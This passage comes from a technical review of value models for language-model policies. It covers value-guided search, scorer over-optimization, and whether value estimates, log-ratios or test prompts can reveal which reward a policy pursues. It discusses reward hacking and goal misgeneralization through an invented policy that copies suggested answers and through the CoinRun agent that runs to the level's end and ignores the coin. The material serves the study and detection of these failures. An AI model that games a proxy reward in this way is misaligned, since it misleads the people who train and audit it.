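The last row comes from a separate check on 35 prompts near the end of training. For the larger policy, the confidence interval includes zero (−0.075 to 0.368), and the top-ranked candidate was no better than average. Ranking was thus weak at the end, despite a clear average gain over the whole run. The value model may have become less useful as the policy changed, or the check may be too small to tell.

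After training, the 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 40.0 percent on four benchmarks without any search, against 36.8 percent for plain GRPO. Each result comes from one training run, and the searches tripled the training time. Replacing the original search with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, under the same value model and budget, gave 36.3 percent, which is no better than GRPO and 3 points below the original search without its extra training loss. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against a value model, since the search algorithm may be the cause.

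### A driving policy that reasons in text

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026) used the reweighting method on two frozen robot policies that write brief reasoning before they act. They fitted one value model to about 49,000 reasoning traces from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy, and another to about 47,000 from DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. Another AI model labeled the traces by judging whether each one described the scene correctly and proposed a suitable action. The value models therefore predict whether the reasoning will be judged correct, which for Alpamayo is different from the chance of driving safely.

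During use, the method reweights the ten most likely tokens only when the predicted chance of correct reasoning drops below a threshold. It expresses g in log-odds and uses a β of 15 for driving. At that strength, a 0.1 advantage in log-odds multiplies a token's probability relative to another's by about 4.5.

On 730 new driving traces, steering raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9 to 90.0 percent. Sampling four traces and keeping the one with the highest value took about as long as steering and reached 85.9 percent. Steering corrected 76 percent of the wrong traces but broke 5.6 percent of the right ones, while best-of-four corrected 46 percent and broke 1.4 percent. The judge that graded these traces had also supplied the training labels. When a different judge graded 100 of the scenes, the rise was smaller, from 67.8 to 79.5 percent.

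In simulated driving, steering reduced collisions from 15.3 to 10.7 percent on the 300 clips where the original policy had strayed more than 30 metres from the reference path. On all 888 clips, the drop from 16.2 to 15.3 percent was not statistically significant. These figures imply that collisions on the other 588 clips rose slightly, from 98 to 104. Selecting clips where the original policy did badly can make any second run look better, but the best-of-four run did not reduce the collision rate on the 300 hard clips.

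For the robot arm, search raised the share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding, which the value model's labels rewarded, from 69.3 to 90.2 percent, but task success stayed at about 78 percent over 1,509 attempts. When Karnik and colleagues replaced the arm's reasoning with gibberish, it succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 86 with its own reasoning. The policy's actions depended little on what its reasoning meant, so making the statements more accurate had almost no effect on task success.

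### What success in search proves about the value model

Suppose a search compares two blocks whose state values differ by d, and the value model ranks the better one higher with probability q. Compared with a random choice, the expected gain is

(q − ½) · d

With q = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the gain is 0.02. Gains from successive choices add up, so three such choices per answer raise accuracy by about 6 points. A value model that is wrong about the order 40 percent of the time can therefore produce gains as large as those in the experiments.

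Liu, Wu and colleagues prove a theorem with a much stricter condition for an idealised version of their search. If every estimate is within ε of the state value and the search makes at most K choices, the expected reward can fall by at most 2Kε. They allow up to ten choices, so an ε of 0.05 permits a loss of 1, the whole range of the reward. Fitted value models are rarely that accurate at every prefix, so the observed gains come from ranking that is right on average.

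Ranking doesn't require calibration. Squaring every score in a block search would leave the same blocks selected. Only the final vote, the exponential reweighting and the averages in tree search depend on the size of the scores, and tuning β or c can partly compensate for poor scaling in these methods.

A model can guide search without estimating state value. Wang and colleagues also trained a scorer on pairs of finished answers to rate the correct one above the incorrect one. Voting with this scorer alone gave 40.6 percent, and search with it gave 42.3 percent. Search can also improve results in ways that have little to do with judging the reasoning. Many unguided answers ran into the length limit, and guided answers were 12 percent shorter on average. A scorer that merely favoured blocks close to a conclusion would have helped some of the unfinished answers reach one.

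The value model's judgments can be coarse. In one example, it gave 0.337 to a block with a critical algebra mistake, a higher score than it gave to more obvious failures in other problems. The search still rejected the block because the alternative scored higher. A search with three choices per answer does not test whether the estimate falls at the mistake itself.

Search could still help to compare a training critic with a value model fitted afterwards. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model further with PPO, which produced a critic. They then searched with the new policy, guided by the value model they had fitted to the old one, and this search beat both kinds of voting. They did not report a search guided by the PPO critic. Searching with each model on the same policy, with the same blocks and budget, would show which ranks that policy's continuations better.

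## How search pushes a value model into error

A value model whose errors are modest on average can make much larger errors when used in search. Search favours candidates that the model overrates, and it reaches text that the policy rarely writes, where the model had little training data. Either problem can occur without the other, and they need different remedies.

### Choosing the highest score selects for error

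Suppose the policy writes 16 blocks from the same prefix, and each leads to a state with a true value of 0.50. The value model scores each block with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 standard deviations, so the highest-scoring block scores about 0.68 on average, 0.18 above its true value. Choosing it does no harm, because all the blocks are equally good, but its score wrongly suggests progress. The average overestimate is 0.06 with two blocks and 0.23 with 64.

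If the blocks' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner of 16 scores about 0.25 above the average, and half of that lead is real. Comparing more candidates then increases both the real gain and the overestimate.

Only errors that differ between candidates affect which one the search selects. An error in estimating the problem's difficulty is the same for all 16 blocks, so it cancels in the comparison.

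A value curve plotted along a searched answer for diagnosis is therefore too high wherever the search made a choice. Sampling fresh continuations from the winning prefix removes the inflation, because the new samples were not used to make the choice.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculated how many candidates a search can usefully compare. They assume one good candidate whose true quality is Δ higher than that of the others, and a scorer with noise σ. Among n candidates, the best score of a bad one is inflated by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)), which exceeds Δ once n passes

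n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

When the noise is 0.1, the limit is 2 candidates for a gap of 0.1, 8 for a gap of 0.2 and 91 for a gap of 0.3, so a slightly better scorer can support a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues' assumptions don't support their conclusion that a search wider than n̂ makes answers worse. If all scores are equally noisy, the good candidate still wins more often than any single bad one. Well past n̂, the search mostly picks a bad candidate, but a random pick would do so even more often. Search does worse than a random pick only when the errors favour worse candidates.

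The experiment compared two scorers, perplexity and the Math-Shepherd process reward model, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. Perplexity measures how predictable the policy's text is under the policy itself. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single sample to a beam search that compares up to 16 candidates per step.

| Policy | Search by perplexity | Search by process reward model |
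|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The two losses are only one to two standard errors in size. If they are real, equal noise can't explain them, so perplexity must favour some wrong answers, perhaps because a wrong step can be very fluent. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) uses the term "inverse inference scaling" for cases where extra sampling lowers accuracy.

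### Text that the policy rarely writes

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found errors in value estimates that favour worse options. They added a tree search to trained Atari agents without further training. The search looked ahead with an exact copy of the game and used each agent's own value estimates. In many games the agents then scored lower than without search, sometimes no better than random play.

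In one Breakout position, the ball was falling and the agent's own estimates correctly favoured moving left. One step later, the estimate after moving left was correctly the lowest, because the agent was about to lose the ball. The estimates after the other moves were too high because the trained agent had rarely made those moves there, so the search moved right. The agent and its one-step search agreed in only 18 percent of positions in Breakout and 1.96 percent in Frostbite. The inconsistency in value estimates from one step to the next was also 1.5 times as large for other moves as for the agent's own in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite.

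Unequal noise alone in the value estimates can make a search worse than the policy. Suppose a familiar option has a true value of 0.60 and a noise of 0.05, while 15 unfamiliar ones have a true value of 0.50 and a noise of 0.10. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar options averages 0.67, so the search usually picks one of them over the better, familiar option. Hallak and colleagues subtracted the expected inflation from the unfamiliar branches. Game scores then rose as the search looked further ahead, more than doubling in several games.

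Language-model searches usually sample their candidates from the policy, so each candidate alone is ordinary text, but drift builds up over repeated choices. Keeping the best of k continuations makes any given text at most k times as likely as it is under the policy, and after t choices the limit is kᵗ. Three choices between two long blocks can therefore make a text at most 8 times as likely. Choosing between two 16-token blocks throughout an 11,000-token answer takes almost 700 choices, and the limit is then too large to restrict the drift.

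Even a value model with no errors can misdirect a search, because state value measures how well the policy does when it continues without search. Suppose one block leaves the policy guessing between two answers, with a state value of 0.50. Another block leaves the problem open, and 40 percent of next blocks solve it while the rest fail, so the state value is 0.40. A search that samples four next blocks and recognises the solution succeeds 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87 percent of the time from the open problem, but only 50 percent of the time from the guess. The exact value model ranks the guess higher, which is correct only for the policy without search.

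### How errors add up over many steps

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a search that makes many choices in a row. A prefix is viable in their model if it can still lead to the correct answer. A score is the true value plus a bounded bias and normally distributed noise σ. If a step offers a viable and b non-viable candidates, the chance that a non-viable one scores highest is at least

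Φ(λ/σ)ᵃ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵇ]

for any cutoff λ. Φ is the normal distribution function, and Γ is the largest lead that a viable candidate has over a non-viable one before noise. The left factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets a lucky error above the cutoff. The right factor is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate gets an error large enough to make up its deficit.

With a noise of 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the bound is about 7 percent for 2 viable and 14 non-viable candidates, but only 0.3 percent for 8 of each. The same scorer is therefore riskier with a weak policy, which writes fewer viable candidates. At 7 percent per step, the chance of still being on a viable path after ten steps is below 50 percent. Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise shrinks as a solution progresses, but in their model longer solutions are still riskier because they require more choices.

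The model treats a bad choice as final, which is too pessimistic for policies that check their work and can recover.

Their remedy changes the choice and leaves the scorer alone. Similar candidates tend to share the same errors, so the search keeps the set of candidates with the highest value of

(sum of scores) − B√(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs, including each candidate with itself)

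where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and B sets the strength of the penalty. For two kept candidates and a B of 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 if they are copies of each other and 0.14 if they are unrelated. Two near-copies must therefore have a combined score about 0.06 higher to be kept.

On 500 competition mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-mini reached 70.2 percent accuracy with this rule, 66.4 percent with ordinary guided search and 65.8 percent with best-of-N. The rule was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary guided search, but these are relative gains, inflated by very low scores on a 30-problem competition. In a test on 100 problems, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the scores, and ordinary search lost 12.7 percent of its accuracy while their rule lost 1.4 percent. The rule doesn't retrain the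 value model, so the model's scores keep their meaning for diagnosis.

### Tree search against best-of-N

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether search is worth the extra compute. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the same developer, on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

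| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best of 8 answers, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |

The differences between best-of-8 and the two searches are not statistically significant, but the searches generated 2.5 to 11 times as many tokens. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 79.8 percent of problems, so the scorer often failed to select a correct answer that the policy had written.

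Monte Carlo tree search has a low average because of a single problem set, on which it scored 31.7 percent and best-of-8 scored 74.0 percent. On the other 22 sets, the search averaged 73.0 percent and best-of-8 averaged 72.6 percent. This version of the search evaluated only finished solutions, so its result is weak evidence about whether the scores of unfinished ones are reliable.

Cinquin and colleagues measured the scores' reliability by distance from the end of the solution, though they describe it as falling with depth. The scores' correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, so it was weakest early on. Even exact state values would follow this pattern to some extent, since much of the outcome is still undecided early in a solution. The drop alone therefore doesn't prove that the scorer is worse at judging early steps.

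Wang and colleagues, who also used this scorer in their work on Value-Guided Search, report that a language model produced its training labels by judging each step, so it was not a retrofitted value model. The result is therefore evidence against search with a general judge of correctness, and only indirectly against search with a model fitted to the policy's own outcomes.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

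DeepSeek also abandoned tree search while developing its R1 reasoning model. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a plan modelled on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek would find answers using Monte Carlo tree search with a pretrained value model, train both the policy and the value model on those answers, and repeat.

There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so DeepSeek limited the number at each node, and the search then tended to get stuck on locally good paths. A fine-grained value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its weaknesses limited the quality of the answers that the next round would learn from.

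The report gives no figures for these attempts and cautions that the failures don't show that the approach can't work. It also says that tree search guided by a pretrained value model can improve a finished model's answers. DeepSeek's experience is therefore evidence against repeated training through search, but hardly any evidence against search with a frozen policy.

### Why some searches gain and others don't

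Value-Guided Search did improve accuracy, and its experiments help explain the difference because they varied several factors separately. The match between scorer and policy seems to matter most. Wang and colleagues guided the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy with different scorers and measured how much search added to a vote weighted by the same scorer. Search added 2.5 points with the value model fitted to that policy's completions, but only 0.4 with either Math-Shepherd or the process reward model that Cinquin and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues suspect that the long reasoning traces were unlike anything in those two models' training data.

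Dalal and colleagues, whose policies wrote shorter answers, also used Math-Shepherd as the scorer and reported gains of 3.4 to 8.9 points. But they compared search with a single sample, whereas Wang and colleagues and Cinquin and colleagues compared it with methods that also generate many answers. Some of the larger gains may come from extra sampling, which a vote or best-of-N would have benefited from too.

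Block size affects both causes of error. With longer blocks, search makes fewer choices and drifts less from the policy's usual text, which may be another reason blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best for Wang and colleagues.

How the final answer is chosen also matters. Wang and colleagues found a clear benefit from search only when they chose among finished answers by weighted vote instead of taking the one with the highest value. Taking the highest value again favors answers the value model overrates, while a vote lets several answers that agree outweigh one overrated answer. The beam search of Cinquin and colleagues had no such vote, and they didn't test whether adding one would have helped.

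### Refitting the value model on guided answers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, blame the weakness of guided decoding on value models trained only on samples from the original policy. They fit the value model repeatedly:

1. Sample four answers per prompt from the policy, score them with a reward model, and fit the value model to those scores.
2. Use the value model to reweight the policy's next tokens, and sample new answers from this guided policy.
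3. Refit the value model on the new answers.

In a block-wise beam search on dialogue, the average reward was 2.8 with a single fit of the value model, 3.1 after one refit and only 3.15 after a second. On summarisation, refitting raised the average only from 4.25 to 4.3, while the policy without guidance scored 3.2. Each round requires additional training.

Refitting seems to help most when guidance is strong. On summarisation, rival methods that used only the original policy's samples, or no value training, lost reward once the guided policy had moved far from the original one, while the refitted model kept gaining. But these methods also differ in other ways, and the same reward model supplied the training labels and scored the results.

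Refitting a value model on guided answers changes what it estimates. In the earlier example of token reweighting, the two tokens led to states with values of 0.2 and 0.6, and guidance raised the probability of the better token from 0.4 to 2/3. If guidance applies only to that choice and the policy then continues alone, the chance of success is 0.47. The refitted model would learn 0.47, although the frozen policy without guidance still succeeds with probability 0.36.

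The higher value is useful for search but misleading for diagnosis, because it may mean either that the policy handles the situation well on its own or that it would succeed only with the guidance. Each further round also carries the previous value model's preferences, including its mistakes, into the behaviour that the next one is fitted to.

A researcher could cover unfamiliar text without this drawback by having the guided policy write only the openings and the original policy complete them alone. The labels would then measure the original policy's success, as they do in the Value-Guided Search dataset. Liu and colleagues did not test this variant. A value model fitted to these labels would still undervalue prefixes that lead to success only if a search later selects good continuations, so search and diagnosis may need separate value models.

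## What a value estimate can and cannot say about a policy's goal

Suppose a value model had no errors at all and gave the exact state value of every prefix for the frozen policy. Whether the policy pursues the reward it collects would still be a further question, and a short argument suggests that value estimates alone can't answer it:

1. A value model estimates how much of one reward a policy will collect from a given prefix.
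2. The person fitting the model chooses the reward by choosing a label for each finished rollout.
3. Suppose the proxy reward and the intended reward agree on every rollout in the fitting data. Both rewards then produce the same labels.
4. The same labels have the same best fit, so the value models for the two rewards have identical targets at every prefix in the data.
5. No comparison of value estimates on those data can therefore show which reward the policy pursues.

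This conclusion depends on the rewards agreeing on every rollout, and it covers only value estimates, so rollouts on other prompts or the policy's token probabilities might still distinguish the rewards.

A critic trained alongside the policy would be no better at detecting exploits than a value model fitted afterward. If training rewards the proxy, an accurate critic gives a high value to the prefix where an exploit begins. Once the exploit is routine, the critic's errors are as small as they would be in a run without exploits.

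### A policy that copies the suggested answer

In an invented example, two policies train on mathematics problems whose prompts include a suggested answer, which is always correct. One, the copier, gives the suggested answer 80 percent of the time. Otherwise it works out the problem and is right half the time, so it gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent of problems right. The other, the solver, ignores the suggestion and also gets 90 percent right. The intended reward is 1 for a correct answer, and the proxy reward is 1 for an answer that matches the suggestion.

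Now suppose half the suggestions are wrong, the copier copies as often as before, and worked answers never happen to match a wrong suggestion.

| Policy | Reward | Value, suggestion correct | Value, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Answer matches the suggestion | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Copier | Answer is correct | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Solver | Answer matches the suggestion | 0.90 | 0 |
| Solver | Answer is correct | 0.90 | 0.90 |

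All four values are 0.90 on the training prompts. Value models fitted only to those prompts have no data from the last column, so they would probably predict about 0.90 for both rewards on a prompt with a wrong suggestion.

Even with rollouts from the new prompts, a value model for the copier's intended reward can predict 0.10 for prompts with wrong suggestions only if it can tell those suggestions from correct ones. A network that can't solve the problems would predict 0.50 for every prompt. Giving the network the correct answer as an extra input removes this difficulty.

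The two policies' value curves may also differ in shape on the training prompts. The copier's value reaches 1 as soon as it commits to the suggestion, whereas the solver's rises as the working proceeds. TRACE, a test for reward hacking, checks for this kind of early success. But an early rise shows only that the policy found a short route to the reward, as a policy also does when it recognises a familiar problem.

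### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, and its theory shows how much behaviour leaves open. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an optimal policy stays optimal if the reward is multiplied by a positive number, or if every step from s to s′ earns an extra

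γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function of the state. Any other change to the reward can make the policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced well-known bugs in hand-made bonus rewards to bonuses that lack this form.

For a language model without discounting (γ = 1), if Φ is zero once the answer ends, the extra rewards along an answer add up to −Φ(prompt), whatever the policy writes. The state value changes to V(s) − Φ(s). In the example about two-digit numbers, the value went from 0.40 to 0.75 and then to 0.05. Setting Φ(s) = V(s) − 0.40 for every unfinished answer makes the whole curve flat at 0.40 without changing the policy or its advantages. The height of a value curve therefore depends partly on when the reward arrives, and only the advantages are the same for every reward in this family.

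*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity about an agent's reward. Representational ambiguity, which no observation can remove, includes the units of the reward and the possibility that the reward is constant, so that every behaviour is optimal. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards explain the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a small reward from square y and pass through it when doing so does not lengthen its path. Moving the walls shows whether the agent also values y.

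Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can recover the reward, up to its units, in a number of experiments that grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerance. In their tests on 10-by-10 mazes with a top reward of 10, the best method that observed only one maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Mixing right and wrong suggestions is an experiment of this kind. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally for one fixed reward in every environment, and a trained network may have no such reward. For example, it may copy suggestions in algebra and ignore them in geometry.

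*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for different kinds of evidence. The rollouts of a perfectly optimal policy leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the policy never visits, except that rewards there must not make leaving the usual path worthwhile. A policy that takes better actions more often, but not always, reveals more about the reward, because its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

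Skalse and colleagues also prove that inferred rewards may not carry over to a new environment. If an action has several possible outcomes, raising the reward for one and lowering it for another can leave the action's average reward unchanged. When the odds of the outcomes change, the original and adjusted rewards no longer have the same average. For every action whose odds differ, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average in the new one. This holds even when the exact value after every action is known, though it requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. Plain text generation doesn't have this problem, because the chosen token fully determines the next prefix, but an agent whose tools start behaving differently does.

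### Collecting rollouts where the rewards disagree

The most direct way to tell two candidate rewards apart is to observe the policy where they conflict. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

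The objection to this test is that it requires knowing most of the answer in advance. Someone has to think of the proxy, build prompts on which it conflicts with the intended reward, and score the intended reward reliably on those prompts. The scored rollouts are then enough to tell the copier from the solver without a value model. In 100 rollouts on prompts that suggest a wrong answer, the copier would get about 10 right and the solver about 90. A value model adds only information about where in each answer the outcome was decided.

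Useful disagreements may already exist in the training records, however, because a policy can learn a proxy that sometimes failed in training. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal at random within a region near the top right corner, and the agent still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large. In a third experiment, the agent trained with twice as many chests as keys and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When keys outnumbered chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing.

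### Fitting one value model per candidate reward

One can also label every rollout twice, once per reward, and fit two value models. For right-or-wrong rewards, the gap between the two values at a prefix is

V_proxy(s) − V_intended(s) = P(only the proxy is earned) − P(only the intended reward is earned)

For the copier on a wrong suggestion, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The gap can miss cases where a policy earns only the proxy reward, because cases where it earns only the intended reward offset them. Fitting a single network to the label "earned the proxy but not the intended reward" is safer. It also avoids combining the errors of two networks, which could be large because the critics tested earlier barely tracked changes in value.

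A policy can earn a reward without pursuing it. For example, a policy that writes long proofs because its problems need them will have a high value for a reward that counts words. The value models predict how much of a reward the policy will collect, but a high value doesn't show that the policy would act differently if its actions no longer earned that reward. Comparing values across candidate rewards also can't identify the policy's goal if that goal isn't among the candidates.

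### Testing whether the policy's choices favour a reward

If a policy pursues a reward, its token choices ought to raise the value for that reward. Averaging the advantages of the policy's own tokens can't test this, because at any prefix they average to zero for every reward. The choices need a comparison, and the natural one is the model before reinforcement learning, called the reference. For a candidate reward, the lift at prefix s is

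Σₐ [π(a | s) − π_ref(a | s)] · V(s followed by a)

A positive lift means that training moved probability towards tokens with a higher value for that reward. Suppose the reference copies the suggestion 50 percent of the time and the copier 80 percent. Where the suggestion is right, copying has a value of 1 and working the problem out 0.5, so the lift is 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15 for both rewards. Where the suggestion is wrong, the lift is +0.30 for matching the suggestion and −0.15 for being correct. Like the other tests, this one needs prompts on which the rewards conflict, but it measures how the policy's choices changed, not just the reward it collects.

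*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a related score for how well a policy's actions can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a candidate reward. A policy that minimises the reward can score as high as one that maximises it, so anyone using the score also has to check which of the two the policy is doing.

**The log-ratio identity** gives this kind of test a theoretical basis. Suppose training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy's token probabilities and the reference's, a measure of how far the two have moved apart. At each prefix, the optimal policy takes the reference's probability for every token a, multiplies it by exp(Q*(s, a)/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

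β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here V* is the value at the prefix and Q* is the value after writing *a*, and both subtract future penalties. The right-hand side is therefore an advantage, and the left-hand side can be computed from two sets of token probabilities alone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the equation still holds when an agent's tools respond at random.

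The copier satisfies the identity exactly if the reference gets one in eight of its worked answers right and β is 0.514. The optimal policy on the training prompts is then to copy 80 percent of the time and get half of the worked answers right. The left-hand side of the identity is +0.24 for copying and −0.47 for working the problem out.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the terms add up to R − V*(prompt) over a whole answer. In the example, training makes every correct answer 1.6 times as likely as under the reference and every wrong answer 0.23 times as likely, whether or not the policy copied. This whole-answer identity can fail when tool responses are random.

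The original argument still holds despite the identity. Where the two rewards agree, they fit the log-ratios equally well. Where they conflict outside the training prompts, training never adjusted the policy, so the identity isn't guaranteed to hold. The identity is more useful when an exploit occurred during training, because it then recovers the advantage for the reward used in training, which may be the proxy.

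### When the identity fails

The identity describes a policy that has reached the exact optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) notes that before a policy reaches the optimum, its log-ratios need not match any consistent set of values. Oh and colleagues assume that public models are close to optimal and admit that this assumption is "barely falsifiable".

Many critic-free runs also have no KL penalty, so they have no β for the identity to use. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) switched the penalty off in its GRPO comparison runs and describes this as common practice. Oh and colleagues argue that the clipping in such methods keeps each token's probability close to the reference's, which limits the KL divergence. Their proof assumes that the ratio of the two probabilities stays within a narrow band around 1. In practice, clipping compares the policy with the version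 that wrote the latest batch, so the policy can drift far from the original model over hundreds of updates. Even a policy that stays close to the reference may not have the particular probabilities the identity requires.

Q* and V* subtract future penalties, so they differ from the values that a retrofitted value model estimates. The copier's ordinary advantages on the training prompts are +0.10 for copying and −0.40 for working the problem out, compared with +0.24 and −0.47 from the log-ratios. Kang and colleagues derive a version with ordinary values for a policy that weighs only the current token's penalty at each step, where the left-hand side equals the ordinary advantage plus β times the KL divergence at that prefix.

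Log-ratios can rank a policy's options but can't show the size of the reward, because doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged (*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, 2026).

The log-ratio method also needs the right reference model. Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the puzzle game Sokoban, then used log-ratios to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The method picked a successful attempt every time when the reference was the true starting model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points when the reference was an earlier version of that model. Outside such controlled tests, developers rarely publish the exact starting model.

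Log-ratios carry information about success. Oh and colleagues used them to predict whether customer-service agents would complete their tasks. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. The researchers chose the best-performing way to combine token scores for each application, which somewhat inflates the results. Success meant completing the intended task, so the experiment doesn't test whether log-ratios can show that an agent is pursuing a different goal.

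In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question. They train a network to pick out the one answer written by the trained model from a set otherwise written by the model before training. Its scores estimate the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a whole answer, and therefore the reward. The scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the reward actually used in training. However, they need a small set of answers already known to be hacks to identify which parts of the reconstructed reward encourage hacking, and the information about what the designers intended comes from those examples. They also acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same policy.

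### Inability and a different goal

A low value for the intended reward may mean that the policy cannot do the task, or that it can but pursues something else. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization requires both low reward in the new situation and behaviour better explained as pursuing some reward than as a fixed habit. A value model for the intended reward gives evidence only about the first condition.

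The copier's value of 0.10 on wrong suggestions could reflect the effect of the suggestions or the difficulty of the problems. The simplest check is to remove the suggestion and sample again. If the copier then solves half the problems, it was able to solve many of them but seldom did when a suggestion was present. If it still solves only a tenth, the wrong suggestions did not lower its success rate, and the low value reflects how hard the problems are.

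A third explanation, that the policy pursues correct answers but trusts the suggestion too much, is harder to exclude. During training, copying the suggestion was always right and working the problem out was right half the time, so a policy that pursued only correct answers would also have learned to copy. Distinguishing misplaced trust from a different goal requires prompts on which the policy has good evidence against the suggestion. If its own working reaches 15, a later check confirms 15, and it still answers with the suggested 14, misplaced trust is a much weaker explanation.

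### Shortcuts in the value model itself

Like the policy, a value model learns from limited data, and it can learn a proxy of its own. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the policy had learned different proxies. Beigi and colleagues note that networks trained to score answers learn to reward length or agreement with the user.

Suppose someone fits a value model to the solver's rollouts on the training prompts, with correct answers as the label. Near the end of an answer, the easiest way to predict the label is to check whether the answer matches the suggestion, which requires no mathematics and is always right on those data. When the solver then writes the correct answer to a prompt with a wrong suggestion, the predicted value drops to nearly 0, although the exact value is 1. An auditor would see the value collapse even though the policy did nothing wrong.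 The same value model would err in the other direction on the copier, giving a value near 1 to an answer that copies a wrong suggestion.

Adding a few wrong suggestions to the fitting data does little to correct this. If they make up 1 percent of the copier's prompts, a network that does not distinguish right from wrong suggestions adds about 0.006 to its expected squared error at the prompt, on top of 0.09 that no network could remove. If they make up half, it adds 0.16. Before attributing a sudden drop in the value estimate to the policy, an auditor should therefore sample continuations from the prefixes on either side of the drop. A hundred from each are enough to tell a real collapse from a shortcut in the value model.

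## A game-playing agent whose critic and policy learned different proxies

A critic trained alongside a policy can mislead an auditor as badly as a flawed value model fitted afterwards. Langosco and colleagues had a critic and clear evidence of how the policy behaved in the game CoinRun, so they could compare the two.

### A coin that was always at the end

CoinRun is a side-scrolling video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies, saws and pits to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. A single network processed the screen and had two outputs, the policy's action probabilities and the critic's value.

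In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right therefore earned the same reward. In the test levels the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right collects many coins by accident, so its success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. They think the gap may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

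The coin may still have influenced the policy slightly. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels was enough to greatly reduce the agent's reliance on the proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

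### The critic's values

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the value at any stage.

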